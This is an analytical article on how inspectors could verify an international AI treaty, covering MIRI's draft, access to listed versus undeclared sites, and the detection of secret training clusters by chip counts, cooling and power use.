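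Britain's AI Security Institute has tried parts of this in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic, an AI company, and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. The participants had no reason to attack each other's systems, but a treaty would have to withstand attacks by states that did.

MIRI's draft is weak on this point. It forbids inspectors to carry data away, but entitles the treaty's technical body to copies of a model from monitored training runs, including the finished version. That body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so a Japanese company that follows the rules could still have its model given to both governments.

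National secrecy laws would offer little protection against an inspector copying a model's weights, because international inspectors usually have immunity and a prosecution would not recover the weights. The treaty would have to limit what inspectors can copy.

### Listed sites or any designated place

Governments could open mainly the AI facilities they choose to list, as India does with its nuclear facilities. A state would list its large commercial data centres, leave out its military ones, and not have to explain why inspectors were visiting an ordinary warehouse. Governments would find this much easier to accept than giving inspectors a right to enter any site, and the list would cover the data centre in the example.

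The states that control the supply of AI chips could widen inspectors' access by selling the chips on condition of inspection, as foreign governments once did with reactors they sold to India. Inspectors would then have the right to inspect each chip wherever it was, even in a building the host state had not listed.

But many chips are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it could trace 15.7 million to an owner. A state could also do permitted work at its listed sites and keep its unlisted chips for secret training, much as India can import uranium for inspected reactors and keep its own for uninspected ones.

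To find secret training, inspectors need a right of entry like Japan's, which covers "any other place". They would use it more often when looking for smaller sites. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 chips by its large cooling plant. One with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Below 10,000 chips, inspectors would increasingly ask to enter ordinary buildings because of a tip or an unusual electricity bill.

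A state could abuse this power by accusing a rival's company just to see inside it. MIRI's draft limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year and requires the United States and China to agree on every one, so either could block an inspection of itself or a friend. Blocking an inspection is much harder under the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it takes a three-quarters vote of the convention's council. Under MIRI's draft, Japan, South Korea and India would have no vote at first, and India has rejected one treaty that gave a few states a privileged position.

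Whether inspectors may visit only listed sites or any place should depend on what the treaty requires. If companies only have to test the models they offer to the public, a list backed by conditions on chip sales may be enough, because a company cannot easily hide a product with millions of users. To enforce a ban on secret training, inspectors need access to any place.

Inspectors' access to AI facilities could be graded, as it is under the Additional Protocol. They would have full access to registered sites from the start. Elsewhere they would first see electricity records and the outside of the building, and could enter only if these did not settle whether it held an unregistered cluster. This would work reasonably well for clusters of 1,000 chips, which draw about a megawatt. It would not work for MIRI's threshold of 16 chips, which draw about as much power as a few electric ovens. MIRI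 expects clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find, so inspectors with the right to enter any building might still not know which one to enter.
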